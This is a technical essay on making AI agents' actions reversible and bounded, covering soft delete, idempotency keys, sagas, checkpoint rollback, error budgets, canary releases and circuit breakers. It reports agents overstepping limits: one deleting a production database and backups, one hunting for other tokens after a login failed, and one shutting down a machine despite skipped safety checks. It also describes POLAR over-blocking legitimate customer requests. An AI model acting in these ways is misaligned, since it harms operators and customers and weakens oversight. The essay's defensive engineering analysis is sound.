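Accounts differ on what happened to the backups and on whether the customer recovered all its data. Crane wrote that the agent's command had deleted the backups, whereas Abdelwahab writes that it made them look unavailable. Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and its statements mention both kinds but don't make clear which it used. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups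 in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, still lists significant data loss. An AI wrote that summary, and it matches the first reports, so a full recovery seems more likely.

The recovery doesn't make the deletion reversible in a sense an operator should rely on, because it depended on Railway's staff finding a copy and choosing to help. The customer eleven days earlier had been told that no copy was available.

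Railway then closed the gap by making volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours too, as its *Changelog #0288* announced. The company also delayed the deletion of backups, and it encourages agents to connect through a service with short-lived tokens that cover only the projects the user picks. Whether data can be recovered still depends on the exact command. When muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in May, in *Production Data Loss*, after replacing a production volume, Railway answered that a deleted volume has the 48-hour grace period but a wiped one cannot be recovered.

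### Reporting that an undo period is running

Some months later, the new undo period confused a user, meirelon, who describes trying to delete an unused volume in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. Railway's command-line program reported the volume as deleted, but it stayed on the list, so the user assumed the deletion had failed and tried four other ways. The deletion had worked, and the volume was being kept for the 48-hour undo period. The user suggested that the program say "queued for deletion — retained for 48h" instead.

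In August, alfer-svg made the same mistake and tried six ways to delete the volume, including attaching it to a new service and deleting that service (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026). The project also held a live production database whose volume had almost the same name.

An agent could easily do this too. Checking the system's state after an action is normally good practice, but here it would have suggested that the deletion had failed. Each further attempt risks deleting the wrong thing. The tool should therefore report that the deletion is pending, when it becomes final and how to cancel it, and any later query should return the same information.

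The operator also has to be able to use the undo. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, 2026) describes a user's attempt in July to rescue a soft-deleted volume from the command line. The volume's status read "Ready", but none of its files would open. Restoring it required a link that Railway had emailed to the administrators. An agent without access to that mailbox cannot use the link, so for the agent this deletion is hard to recover (R3), even though an administrator can reverse it with a click. The harness should pass such notices to someone who can act on them.

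An undo button can also mislead users by appearing to reverse more than it can. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that work through a screen, the undo window marks every effect it cannot reverse.

### Which design fits which action

Soft delete suits data that an agent removes or replaces. It should be the default on every interface, since an undo option that callers must request protects only the careful ones. Deleted data should be kept for longer than people take to notice an error. A firm that discovers after a month that its contracts are missing could not recover them if the system kept deleted data for only 48 hours.

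**Drafts and staged changes** suit work that can wait for a review, such as a letter or a new server configuration. Railway's website collects changes to a project and shows them together before they take effect, and the user can discard them individually. A reviewer who sees the whole set can notice conflicts that are hard to see from one change alone.

**Delayed sending** suits messages, payments and orders, which are hard or impossible to take back once sent. Agents that catch their own errors usually do so within a few steps, so even a short delay can help. CoAgent goes further and blocks emails and payments until the agents with priority have committed their work. Delays don't work for urgent messages.

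**Copies out of the agent's reach** suit anything the firm can't replace. A backup that the agent can delete is no safer from it than the original. Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for one kind of database, advises keeping further copies elsewhere, either in a separate storage area at Railway or with another provider. Only copies with another provider would be safe from an agent with a token like the one in the PocketOS case. The guide also recommends restoring a copy on a schedule and recording how long it took and how old the data was, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work.

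**Narrow permissions** suit every agent, because an action the agent cannot take never has to be undone. The limits must also apply to any key the agent might find. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists errors made by the company's coding agent, including searching through files for other tokens after a login failed. Something similar happened at PocketOS, so a long-lived token on the agent's machine should count as one of the agent's permissions.

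**Human confirmation** is for actions that can't be made reversible. Crane proposed that destructive commands should require a confirmation that no agent can complete, and suggested typing the volume's name, a text message or an email. An agent can easily type a name, so a message to a separate device is the better choice.

### Confirmation against undo

People who must confirm every action an agent takes see so many prompts that they stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the company also gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to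 about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic was promoting an automatic checker, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. But other research supports this result. In a randomised study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants reviewing an agent's actions approved 40 per cent of the prompts in which it overstepped its task. Letting people write rules in advance was even less effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

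People examine some approval requests more closely than others. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission prompts. They may reject a plan just because they want a different approach, but the difference is a reason to ask for approval rarely, and for something worth reading.

Undo works even if nobody was paying attention when the error happened. Anthropic relies on this when it lets its agent edit files inside a project without asking, because developers can review the edits in the project's version history. The storage needed for undo costs money, though often very little. The volume that meirelon could not get rid of cost about two cents a month. Undo can also delay permanent deletion. Railway told alfer-svg that it could not shorten the 48-hour wait, which could be awkward for a firm that has promised to erase somebody's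 data the same day.

The main limit of undo is that it can't reverse the disclosure of a secret. In October 2026, an intruder broke into Railway and decrypted customers' variables, the settings in which programs often keep passwords and keys. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of affected workspaces at up to about 100,000. Soft deletes and backups can't make those variables secret again. The owners of a stolen key can only replace it, which stops further use but doesn't reverse anything the thief has already done. An agent that posts a key on a public page leaves its operator in the same position, so disclosures need to be checked before they happen.

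A program could also refuse every action that has no undo. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested this on simulated customer service. Before each change, POLAR looks for a series of steps that would reverse it and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores highest, a compensating action scores less and an irreversible effect scores 0. The whole series is only as good as its weakest step:

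reversibility = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)

POLAR blocks the change if the result is below 0.80 or if it finds no way to undo the change. Across six models and three kinds of service, this improved the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations. Four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, while the two strongest lost points. In a separate test, a version of POLAR that recognised no way to undo any airline booking, and so refused nearly all changes, gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Searching for a way to undo changes may therefore have added no benefit beyond that of simply refusing them.

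In the shop tasks, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which are often what a customer wants. gpt-oss-120B's score on these tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. An action's reversibility indicates how much an error would matter, but not whether the action is an error, so a person who knows what was requested should review irreversible actions.

The prompt must then give the person enough information to judge the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the action can be undone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the person may need information that the action itself does not contain. The request that deleted PocketOS's database identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. A useful prompt would have stated that the volume held the live database,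 that the task concerned only staging, and that the deletion could not be undone.

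## Saving checkpoints, rolling back and retrying safely

Reversing a long series of actions one by one takes time, and it is easy to miss one. The harness can instead save checkpoints of the work at intervals and return to one when something goes wrong. This is called a rollback, and it works well for anything the harness controls. But it does not undo changes in other organisations' systems, so a restored agent may repeat a payment because it no longer has a record of making it.

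### What a checkpoint can restore

An agent's work changes three kinds of state:

- the agent's own context and memory, which the harness can save as text
- the files and processes it works on, which the harness can copy if they are on a machine it controls
- the outside services it has called, such as a bank or a mail provider, which keep their own records

Suppose an agent does a firm's bookkeeping and has to pay a supplier's invoice for $1,200.

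1. The harness saves a checkpoint with the agent's context and the firm's ledger, a file that lists the invoice as unpaid.
2. The agent sends a payment request, and the bank transfers $1,200.
3. The agent marks the invoice as paid in the ledger.
4. While tidying the ledger, the agent deletes a column by mistake, so the harness restores the checkpoint.
5. The column is back, but the ledger lists the invoice as unpaid again and the agent's context contains no payment. The bank's records still show the transfer.
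6. The agent finds an unpaid invoice and pays it a second time.

The restore worked as intended, and in doing so removed both pieces of evidence that could have prevented the second payment. Restoring the whole machine would not have helped either, because the bank's records are not on it.

Common agent frameworks, the ready-made software from which many builders assemble a harness, do little to prevent this. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, looked at 12 major frameworks and found reports of problems with side effects for all of them, mostly repeated calls, including emails sent twice and customers charged twice. None ensured that a tool call takes effect only once. Some of the repeats had causes other than a rollback, and the reports don't show how often the problem occurs.

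### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label on a request that lets the receiver recognise a repeat. When an agent asks a bank to make a payment, the bank stores the key with the result. If a request with the same key arrives later, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money. Keys also help when there has been no rollback, because the agent can safely resend a request with the same key if the bank made the payment but its reply got lost.

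This works only if the second request has the same key as the first. In *UndoBench*, the harness computes the key from the task, the tool's name and the call's exact arguments. A program that repeats a call sends the same arguments, but a language model may word them differently. If the payment reference is "Invoice 4471" the first time and "Payment for invoice 4471" the second, the keys differ and the bank treats the second request as new. A model that makes up its own key can cause the same problem.

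A key based on the arguments can also block a legitimate payment. If a firm owes a supplier two identical payments, both requests will have the same key, and the bank will make only one payment. The harness should therefore build the key from something that identifies the intended action, such as the invoice number, and store it outside the checkpoint before sending the request. If a later request for the same invoice has a different amount or recipient, a person should review it.

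### What keys added in UndoBench

*UndoBench* pairs each run that contains a fault with an otherwise identical run without one. In the main experiment, two small Llama models carried out 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. The fault was a lost acknowledgement, in which the service made the change but the agent received an error. The recovery rate, averaged over three ways of handling the fault, was 46.7 per cent, compared with a success rate of 83.5 per cent without the fault.

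Recovery rose from 42.8 per cent with plain retries to 53.5 per cent when the harness added idempotency keys, but the gain was not statistically significant because it came from a few workflows. Only three of the 12 services honoured the keys, and in those three the agents always recovered. Three others avoided duplicates for different reasons, such as a database that did not apply the same change twice. In five of the remaining six, every retry after a lost acknowledgement produced a duplicate.

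The researchers then tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The models recovered in 33 per cent of cases when only three of the 12 services honoured the keys, and in 97 per cent, with no duplicates, when all 12 did. An operator should therefore test whether each service recognises a repeated key, since many may ignore it.

Keys also don't help when a change stops halfway. The table shows how often the commercial models recovered on four workflows in which a fault could occur at any of three points.

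| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Acknowledgement lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the service's state, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If an agent fails before making a change, it can safely retry because nothing has happened yet. If it fails afterward, a check can show that the work is already done. If it fails partway through, it has to finish or remove a half-made change, and checking before retrying helped in only one of the four workflows. In another, a leftover lock file blocked the agent, and in a third, the check did not show the partly uploaded data. The researchers added the checking method after the main study, so its results are more exploratory.

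### A record of effects already released

If a service does not recognise keys, the harness needs its own record of the agent's external actions. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a design for agent systems, logs every action with a unique ID, a time, a source, a destination and a status of incomplete or complete. The harness should write the entry before it sends the request, because otherwise a crash straight after sending would leave no record of the request.

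After a rollback, the harness compares each new call with the record. If the record marks the action as complete, the harness returns the old result. If the action is marked incomplete, the harness has to query the service, because the record alone can't show whether the action took effect. One method in *UndoBench* kept a local journal of calls but couldn't query the services, and it recovered in 43.9 per cent of cases, hardly better than plain retrying.

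The record should include approvals as well as payments. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval and authorises payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to compare another supplier. If the harness checks only the restored files, it may ask for the approval again or let the agent pay the second supplier too.

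They also prove that a list of calls and approvals is not enough. The record has to show which calls refer to the same action, because you can't tell from the wording of a call such as "approve purchase 42" whether it repeats an earlier approval or needs a new one. A rewritten request causes the same problem for idempotency keys.

### Sagas: a booking that fails at the third step

An agent that has to abandon a half-done task needs more than protection against repeated actions. It can use a saga, a method that the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987. A saga divides the work into steps and gives each step a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

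For example, an agent might have to book a flight, a hotel and a place on a training course. The flight costs $400 and has a $40 cancellation fee. The hotel costs $250 and can be cancelled for free.

| Order | Action | Result | Net cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book the flight | Confirmed | $400 |
| 2 | Book the hotel | Confirmed | $650 |
| 3 | Book the course | Refused: no places left | $650 |
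| 4 | Cancel the hotel | Full refund | $400 |
| 5 | Cancel the flight | Refund minus the fee | $40 |

The reverse order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the hotel gave a discount to people with a flight booking, cancelling the flight first could change the terms of the hotel booking.

The saga ends with no bookings, but the firm has lost $40. It could have avoided the loss by booking the course first, the step most likely to fail. In general, steps that may fail should come early, and steps that are expensive or impossible to compensate should come last.

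If the third step times out instead of being refused, the course provider might have made the booking without its reply arriving, so the harness has to check whether the booking exists before it cancels anything. If a cancellation fails, the harness should retry it with the same idempotency key and, if that doesn't work, give a person the list of bookings that are still open.

### From undo for operators to STRATUS

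Brown and Patterson argued in 2001 that builders of Internet services should expect errors. For *Undo for Operators* (2003), they built an email store that let a human operator rewind the system, repair the fault and replay the users' email. Without the replay, rewinding would also erase the work users had done since the error.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the outcome of an agent's action than to check the action in advance. Waiting to judge the outcome is reasonable only if they can reverse a bad one, so GoEX pairs actions with ways to undo them. For a call to an outside service, it looks up a reverse call in a table that the developer can fill in beforehand. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether the reverse call worked. For databases, it can leave a transaction open until the user accepts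 or rejects the result. For files, it uses the version-control program Git.

A reverse call written by a model may be wrong, so for databases and files GoEX can first try the action and its undo on a test copy. When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the agent's access instead. The paper gives no measurements of how well the design works. In 2025, SagaLLM, by Edward Chang and Longling Geng, brought transaction guarantees to plans that several agents carry out.

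Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, applied undo to agents that repair failures in cloud systems. Such an agent starts with a system that is already broken and can easily make it worse. STRATUS therefore measures the severity of the failure before and after each attempted repair:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. STRATUS saves the state, runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. It keeps the changes if severity is the same or lower, and otherwise undoes them. It tracks the agent's changes in a stack and reverses the latest one first. It rejects actions it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

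Each attempt ends no worse than it began, so severity after any attempt can't exceed its starting level. This assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, each attempt has a limited length, and undo restores the earlier state exactly. The researchers acknowledge that exact undo is hard when a change affects outside systems.

The rule also permits temporary harm. In one example from the STRATUS paper, an attempt to install a faulty program raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. Customers would experience the more severe problems in the meantime. The rule covers only what the formula measures, so STRATUS would keep a change that corrupted data without setting off an alert.

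Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a collection of simulated cloud failures. The best of the other agents solved 6. STRATUS solved only 2 without retries and 3 with retries but no undo, so retrying helped little unless the effects of the previous attempt were undone first. But with undo and retries, it took an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 for a single attempt.

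In ITBench, another set of problems, STRATUS solved 9 of 18. Eight of those successes depended on the simulated fault disappearing when the agent restarted the failing component. A real fault, such as a wrong setting, would usually remain after a restart. The samples are also small and the model is old, so comparing STRATUS with and without undo is more informative than looking at its success rates.

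### Going back with a lesson

A restored agent may make the same error again, which is why Wang and colleagues judged that a restore would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. Two methods published in August and September 2026 therefore give the restored agent information from the failed attempt.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to go back and to which checkpoint. The harness restores the agent's context and working folder to that point and adds the agent's note on what it tried and learned. It takes the earlier tool results from the log instead of running those calls again. Rolling back does not undo calls made to outside services after the checkpoint.

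In one task, an agent had to repair an astronomy program and then catalogue a set of image files, six of them deliberately malformed. It used a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that continued from there made new malformed files, but they did not match the originals. An agent that started over recovered the originals but lost its repairs to the program, and still had not finished after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before the cataloguing, with its repairs intact and a note about the wrong setting. It avoided that setting and met all ten requirements.

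On 82 engineering tasks that the researchers adapted from other benchmarks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2 per cent of the time when it carried on after a failure, 78.0 per cent when it started over with notes and 87.8 per cent with AgentRewind. These tasks suit the method because many involve changes that ordinary tools cannot reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate rose only from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent, about four more tasks out of 89. In both tests, the agent relied on outside feedback to learn that its work had failed.

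The researchers also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time on the 82 tasks:

| What the rollback did | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Restored context and files, kept a note | 87.8% |
| Left the agent's context as it was | 65.9% |
| Kept no note | 51.2% |
| Left the files as they were | 43.9% |
| No rollback at all | 62.2% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than no rollback, because it left the agent with a history that did not match the files. Every rollback creates the same mismatch with outside services unless the harness tells the agent which effects remain.

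In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer, which is a separate call to the same model, decides whether to roll back. The harness then looks for the latest checkpoint that avoids the cause of the failure, to save as much good work as possible. On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67.9 per cent of tasks without any recovery method. Rollback alone raised this to 69.4 per cent, a written lesson alone to 70.5 per cent, and both together to 76.8 per cent.

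Averaged over three benchmarks, the method beat the best alternative by 3.0 to 6.6 points, depending on the model. But rollback does not always help. An earlier method, GA-Rollback, averaged 47.7 per cent with DeepSeek-V3, compared with 62.9 per cent for an agent with no recovery method. Rolling back too readily can throw away good work, and on ScienceWorld GA-Rollback went back about three times per task, while the new method did so about once.

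### How often to save

Frequent saving takes time, while infrequent saving means losing more work in each rollback. Let s be the time a save takes, measured in steps of the agent's work, e the chance per step that the agent needs a rollback, and k the number of steps between saves. A rollback loses about k/2 steps on average, so the extra cost per step is

cost = s/k + ek/2

This is lowest when

k = √(2s/e)

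If an agent needs a rollback once in 50 steps and a save takes a tenth as long as a step, the best interval between saves is about three steps. If the save copies a large database and takes as long as two steps, the best interval is about 14 steps.

The formula assumes that somebody notices the error immediately. In the command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the first visible sign typically came about ten steps after the decisive error. The latest checkpoints may therefore already contain it, so the harness should keep older ones too. AgentRewind saves after every model call and tool call and offers the agent up to 80 places to return to.

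Besides saving at fixed intervals, the harness should save just before each call to an outside service and again as soon as it has confirmed the result. If the call makes a payment, for example, and a later step fails, the agent can return to the checkpoint after the payment, where its context and the ledger both show that it has paid.

Reviews can be less frequent than saves because each review requires another model call. Yu and colleagues' system saves before every action but schedules a review every four to eight steps, or sooner if the last review found signs of trouble. The agent can also request a review. Combining scheduled and requested reviews did best in their tests, but with scheduled reviews alone, a fixed interval did slightly better than a flexible one. The range of four to eight steps is therefore only a starting point for testing.

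### What a restore must keep

The lesson an agent records should include why the last attempt failed and under what conditions. "Do not use the catalogue program" would rule out the right approach as well as the wrong one, so a more specific lesson such as "this setting overwrites unreadable files" is better. Yu and colleagues keep the goal, facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure outside the checkpoint. They leave out the agent's current state because a note such as "the cup is on the table" may be false after the rollback.

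A rollback does not change outside services, however, so the restored context must still record what the agent did there, such as paying an invoice. The harness should add a list of released effects to that context, including any whose outcome is unknown, along with their idempotency keys and the approvals already used. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, likewise argue that outside commitments must remain traceable to the internal state that authorised them. They surveyed 435 works and found that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving an agent's state than on recovering it.

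The harness should also store the rollback count outside the checkpoint. Otherwise, each rollback resets the count, and the agent can repeat the cycle indefinitely. STRATUS allows nine retries, and in the AgentRewind experiments, a run ended after five consecutive submissions failed on the same requirement. When an agent reaches such a limit, the harness should leave the system in its last good state and pass the notes from the failed attempts to a person.

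## Limits, staged rollouts and error budgets for agent actions

A rollback deals with one error. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day will keep making errors, so its operator also has to decide how many are acceptable, how far each can spread and what happens when there are too many. Companies that run large internet services have faced these decisions for years. More than two decades ago, Google developed site reliability engineering (SRE), a way of running services on the assumption that parts of them will fail.

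### Objectives and error budgets

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in its first book on site reliability engineering, says the company does not aim for services that never fail because each further improvement in reliability can cost 100 times as much as the one before, and users rarely notice it. Someone whose phone works 99 per cent of the time can't tell a service that is 99.99 per cent reliable from one that is 99.999 per cent reliable.

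Instead, the people responsible for a service choose a service level objective, the share of requests that should succeed over a set period. The failures this leaves room for are the error budget:

error budget = (1 − objective) × number of requests

A service that aims to handle 99.99 per cent of its 2.5 million daily requests successfully has an error budget of 250 failures a day. Developers can release new versions as long as some of the budget remains. When it runs out, releases stop while engineers make the service more stable. This works only if the engineers have the authority to stop a release.

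An agent's error budget counts actions instead of requests. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day under a 99.9 per cent objective is allowed 10 errors a day, or 300 in 30 days. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes tying the agent's permissions to this budget. The agent would do more on its own while much of the budget remains, decisions would return to people as it shrinks, and any expansion would stop when it runs out.

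Operators can detect trouble early by tracking the burn rate, which is the actual share of errors divided by the share allowed. If 50 of a day's 10,000 actions are wrong and the objective allows 10, the burn rate is 5, and a 30-day budget will last six days at that rate. An agent that exactly meets the objective will still make between 4 and 17 errors on nearly all days, so 15 errors in one day is weak evidence of a problem and 50 is strong evidence.

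Microsoft's *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), a draft standard for software that supervises agents, sets a warning at a burn rate of 2 and a critical alert at 10. When the budget runs out, the software only sends an alert by default, but it can also freeze new versions, slow the agent down or cut it off. The draft's formula is flawed because it divides the allowed share of errors by the number of seconds in the period, so a single error in 10,000 actions would set off the critical alert.

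### How many clean actions are enough

Before giving an agent more freedom, an operator needs evidence that its error rate is low. If the agent errs with probability p on each action, independently of the others, its chance of n actions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

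(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Showing that an agent errs less than once in 1,000 actions takes about 3,000 actions without an error, or about 4,700 in total if one error occurs. To have a good chance of passing, the agent must be much better than the target. An agent that averages one error in 1,000 actions has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without an error, while one that averages one in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance.

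Short trials are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. The AWS guide *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes scoring an agent on its last 50 actions. An agent with an error rate of 6 per cent could complete 50 actions without a mistake, yet at that rate the agent above would make 600 errors a day.

The actions must also be independent, and actions within one task usually aren't. Suppose that 3,000 error-free actions come from 30 tasks of 100 actions each, and that the correlation between actions in the same task is 0.1. Each task then counts as about 9 independent actions, by the formula for panels of judges. We can then conclude only that the error rate is below roughly 1.1 per cent, which is about ten times the intended limit.

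Repeating the same test is often more useful for an agent than for ordinary software, because an agent can respond differently to the same request. If an agent picks the wrong folder one time in twenty, a single run has a 95 per cent chance of missing the problem. Testers need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

### A separate budget for final actions

If an agent's objective allows ten errors a day, the agent meets it whether all ten are wrong labels on support tickets, which a person can fix in a few minutes, or nine are wrong labels and the tenth deletes a customer's only copy of its records. In a similar example from Google, a contacts app that fails to load profile pictures is an annoyance, but one that shows a user's private contacts to another user can justify taking the whole service down.

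The table shows how an average hides this. The costs are invented, and both kinds of action have an error rate of 0.1 per cent.

| | Labelling tickets | Deleting records |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 9,980 | 20 |
| Expected errors a day | 9.98 | 0.02 |
| Harm per error | $2 | $500,000 |
| Expected harm a day | $20 | $10,000 |

Deletions make up 0.2 per cent of the agent's actions but almost all of the expected harm. The agent deletes the wrong records about once every 50 days, and its error count looks normal the rest of the time.

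Final actions therefore need their own error budget, which should usually be zero, so that one wrong deletion suspends the agent's permission to delete. Testing can't replace this rule. At 20 deletions a day, it would take 150 days to collect 3,000 without an error, and that result would still be compatible with seven wrong deletions a year. Showing an error rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 41 years. An independent check before each deletion is better protection. The operator should count the wrong deletions that the check stops, because they reveal a problem before it does harm.

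A combined score, like an average, can hide a low score on one quality. The AWS scheme scores agents out of 100 on five qualities, with safety worth 20 points. An agent with full marks on the other four and none on safety would score 80, enough for the second-highest level of permission, so AWS sets a separate minimum for safety.

### Cells that contain an error

In a talk for AWS, Kang (2025) defines blast radius as the maximum impact a failure might have. One way to reduce it is to divide a service into cells, each serving some of the customers and having its own copy of everything it needs. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship, which keep a hole in the hull from flooding the whole vessel.

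A firm with ten cells could give the agent in each one its own data and login details, so that an error would reach only a tenth of the customers. Separate login details matter as much as separate data, because one token that opens every cell removes the protection, as happened at PocketOS.

Amazon's recent outages show how much these boundaries matter, whatever part AI played in them. In March 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Amazon had held a mandatory meeting about AI-related incidents with a "high blast radius". Amazon replied that the meeting was routine and that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its own systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. An interruption in December 2025 affected one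 service in one of Amazon's 39 regions. A *Financial Times* report blamed AI, but Amazon rejected that account and attributed the interruption to a role with the wrong permissions. It then introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Cells protect against an agent's error only if the other cells don't make the same one. Like reviewers, agents can fail together because they are copies of one model or share a source. *Airlock* (2026) tested a group of agents that prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, using six set-ups and models including Qwen 3.8, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. In every run where a calendar entry had been deliberately corrupted, the agent that read it accepted the false booking. When the error entered at the top of the group, at least six other agents based their work on it.

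In 20 runs with Gemma 4 and the commercial models, the agents took 75 wrong actions after an alert went off, such as switching on the wrong lamps. When the system isolated the affected agents after the alert, there were none. The experiment shows that a shared source of information can spread one error to every cell that reads it. It doesn't show that the agents were careless, since they may have had no reason to doubt a plausible booking.

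### Canary releases

Google has had so many outages caused by new versions that it assumes any release may contain bugs, according to Hilton's *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (2017). Its engineers therefore use canarying, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating the result. Depending on the result, the change goes to everyone, engineers withdraw it, or the system refers the decision to a person.

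Brooker (2022), an engineer who writes about large cloud systems, points out that releasing a change in steps reduces how much of the system a fault affects, though it doesn't make the fault less likely. The steps have to be far enough apart for problems to appear. According to Amazon's own account, quoted by the code-review software company Graphite, it typically waits at least one hour after the first machine, twelve hours after the first group of regions and two to four hours after each later group. The system also waits for a minimum number of requests, such as 100.

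The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. The estimate is for ordinary software, not AI agents.

A new release of an agent can be a new model, a new instruction or a changed tool. Suppose a new version gets 5 per cent of its actions wrong. It will make 500 errors on the first day if it takes over all 10,000 daily actions, but five if it takes over 1 per cent of them.

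A canary of that size is much worse at finding small changes. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, each version must take about 23,000 actions. At 100 actions a day, the trial would last almost eight months. A minimum of 100 requests will often reveal a program that crashes, but it is not enough for an agent, because one with an error rate of 3 per cent could still complete 100 actions without an error. The waits may also be too short for errors that take weeks to notice.

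A model update is the hardest release to stage because it can change the agent in every cell at once. The firm that runs the agent should use a fixed version of the model if the provider offers one, and move to the next version one cell at a time. The old version's error-free actions don't count towards the new version's record. Providers eventually withdraw old versions, so the firm needs to have its tests for the new version ready before then.

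*AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on how Google uses agents to run its services, warns that AI now helps developers make changes so quickly that rolling back to an earlier version may also remove important fixes made since. It recommends switches that turn off a single feature. A separate switch for each of an agent's tools would let an operator turn off the faulty one and leave the others running.

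### Rate limits and circuit breakers

A rate limit caps how often an agent can take a certain kind of action. Together with a cap on the size of each action, it also limits the damage:

greatest loss = largest loss per action × actions per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

An agent limited to 30 refunds an hour of up to $100 each can lose $12,000 if stopping it takes four hours. Fifty copies that each have this limit can lose $600,000, so the limit should cover all the copies together.

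Spending on the model itself also needs a cap. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, but the list can't be used to estimate how common overruns are because it contains only failures. An agent's code can't bypass a cap enforced on the model provider's servers, but that cap doesn't cover spending with other providers. AWS's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations* recommends hard limits on tool calls, tokens and session length.

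Actions that are harmless individually can do damage in combination. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore recommends nested limits, starting with a sandbox around the process, followed by restrictions on files and networks, then rate limits and a spending cap. Tighter limits also reduce what the agent can do, so the aim is the tightest set that still lets it finish its work.

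A circuit breaker cuts off a component after repeated failures. In Microsoft's draft standard, each failure adds one to a count and each success subtracts one, to a minimum of zero. When the count reaches five, the breaker blocks the agent until a person resets it.

If every action fails, this breaker opens after five actions. If half of them fail at random, it opens after 30 on average. If 10 per cent fail, it takes about 83,000 actions, and the agent will have made about 8,300 errors by then. The error budget therefore has to catch a steady stream of errors, while a breaker like this stops a sudden breakdown.

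The breaker should also open when a safety check stops working. Microsoft's account of Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, shows what can happen otherwise. The agent had to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine, but the logging service became unavailable after the third. The agent went ahead because its memory contained a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe. Microsoft concluded that such controls belong outside the agent's reach.

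### Errors that look like success

All these methods depend on counting errors. A web server usually returns an error code when a request fails, so a program can keep count. But when an agent's tool reports success for a wrong action, as with the misfiled contracts, neither the budget nor the breaker counts the error.

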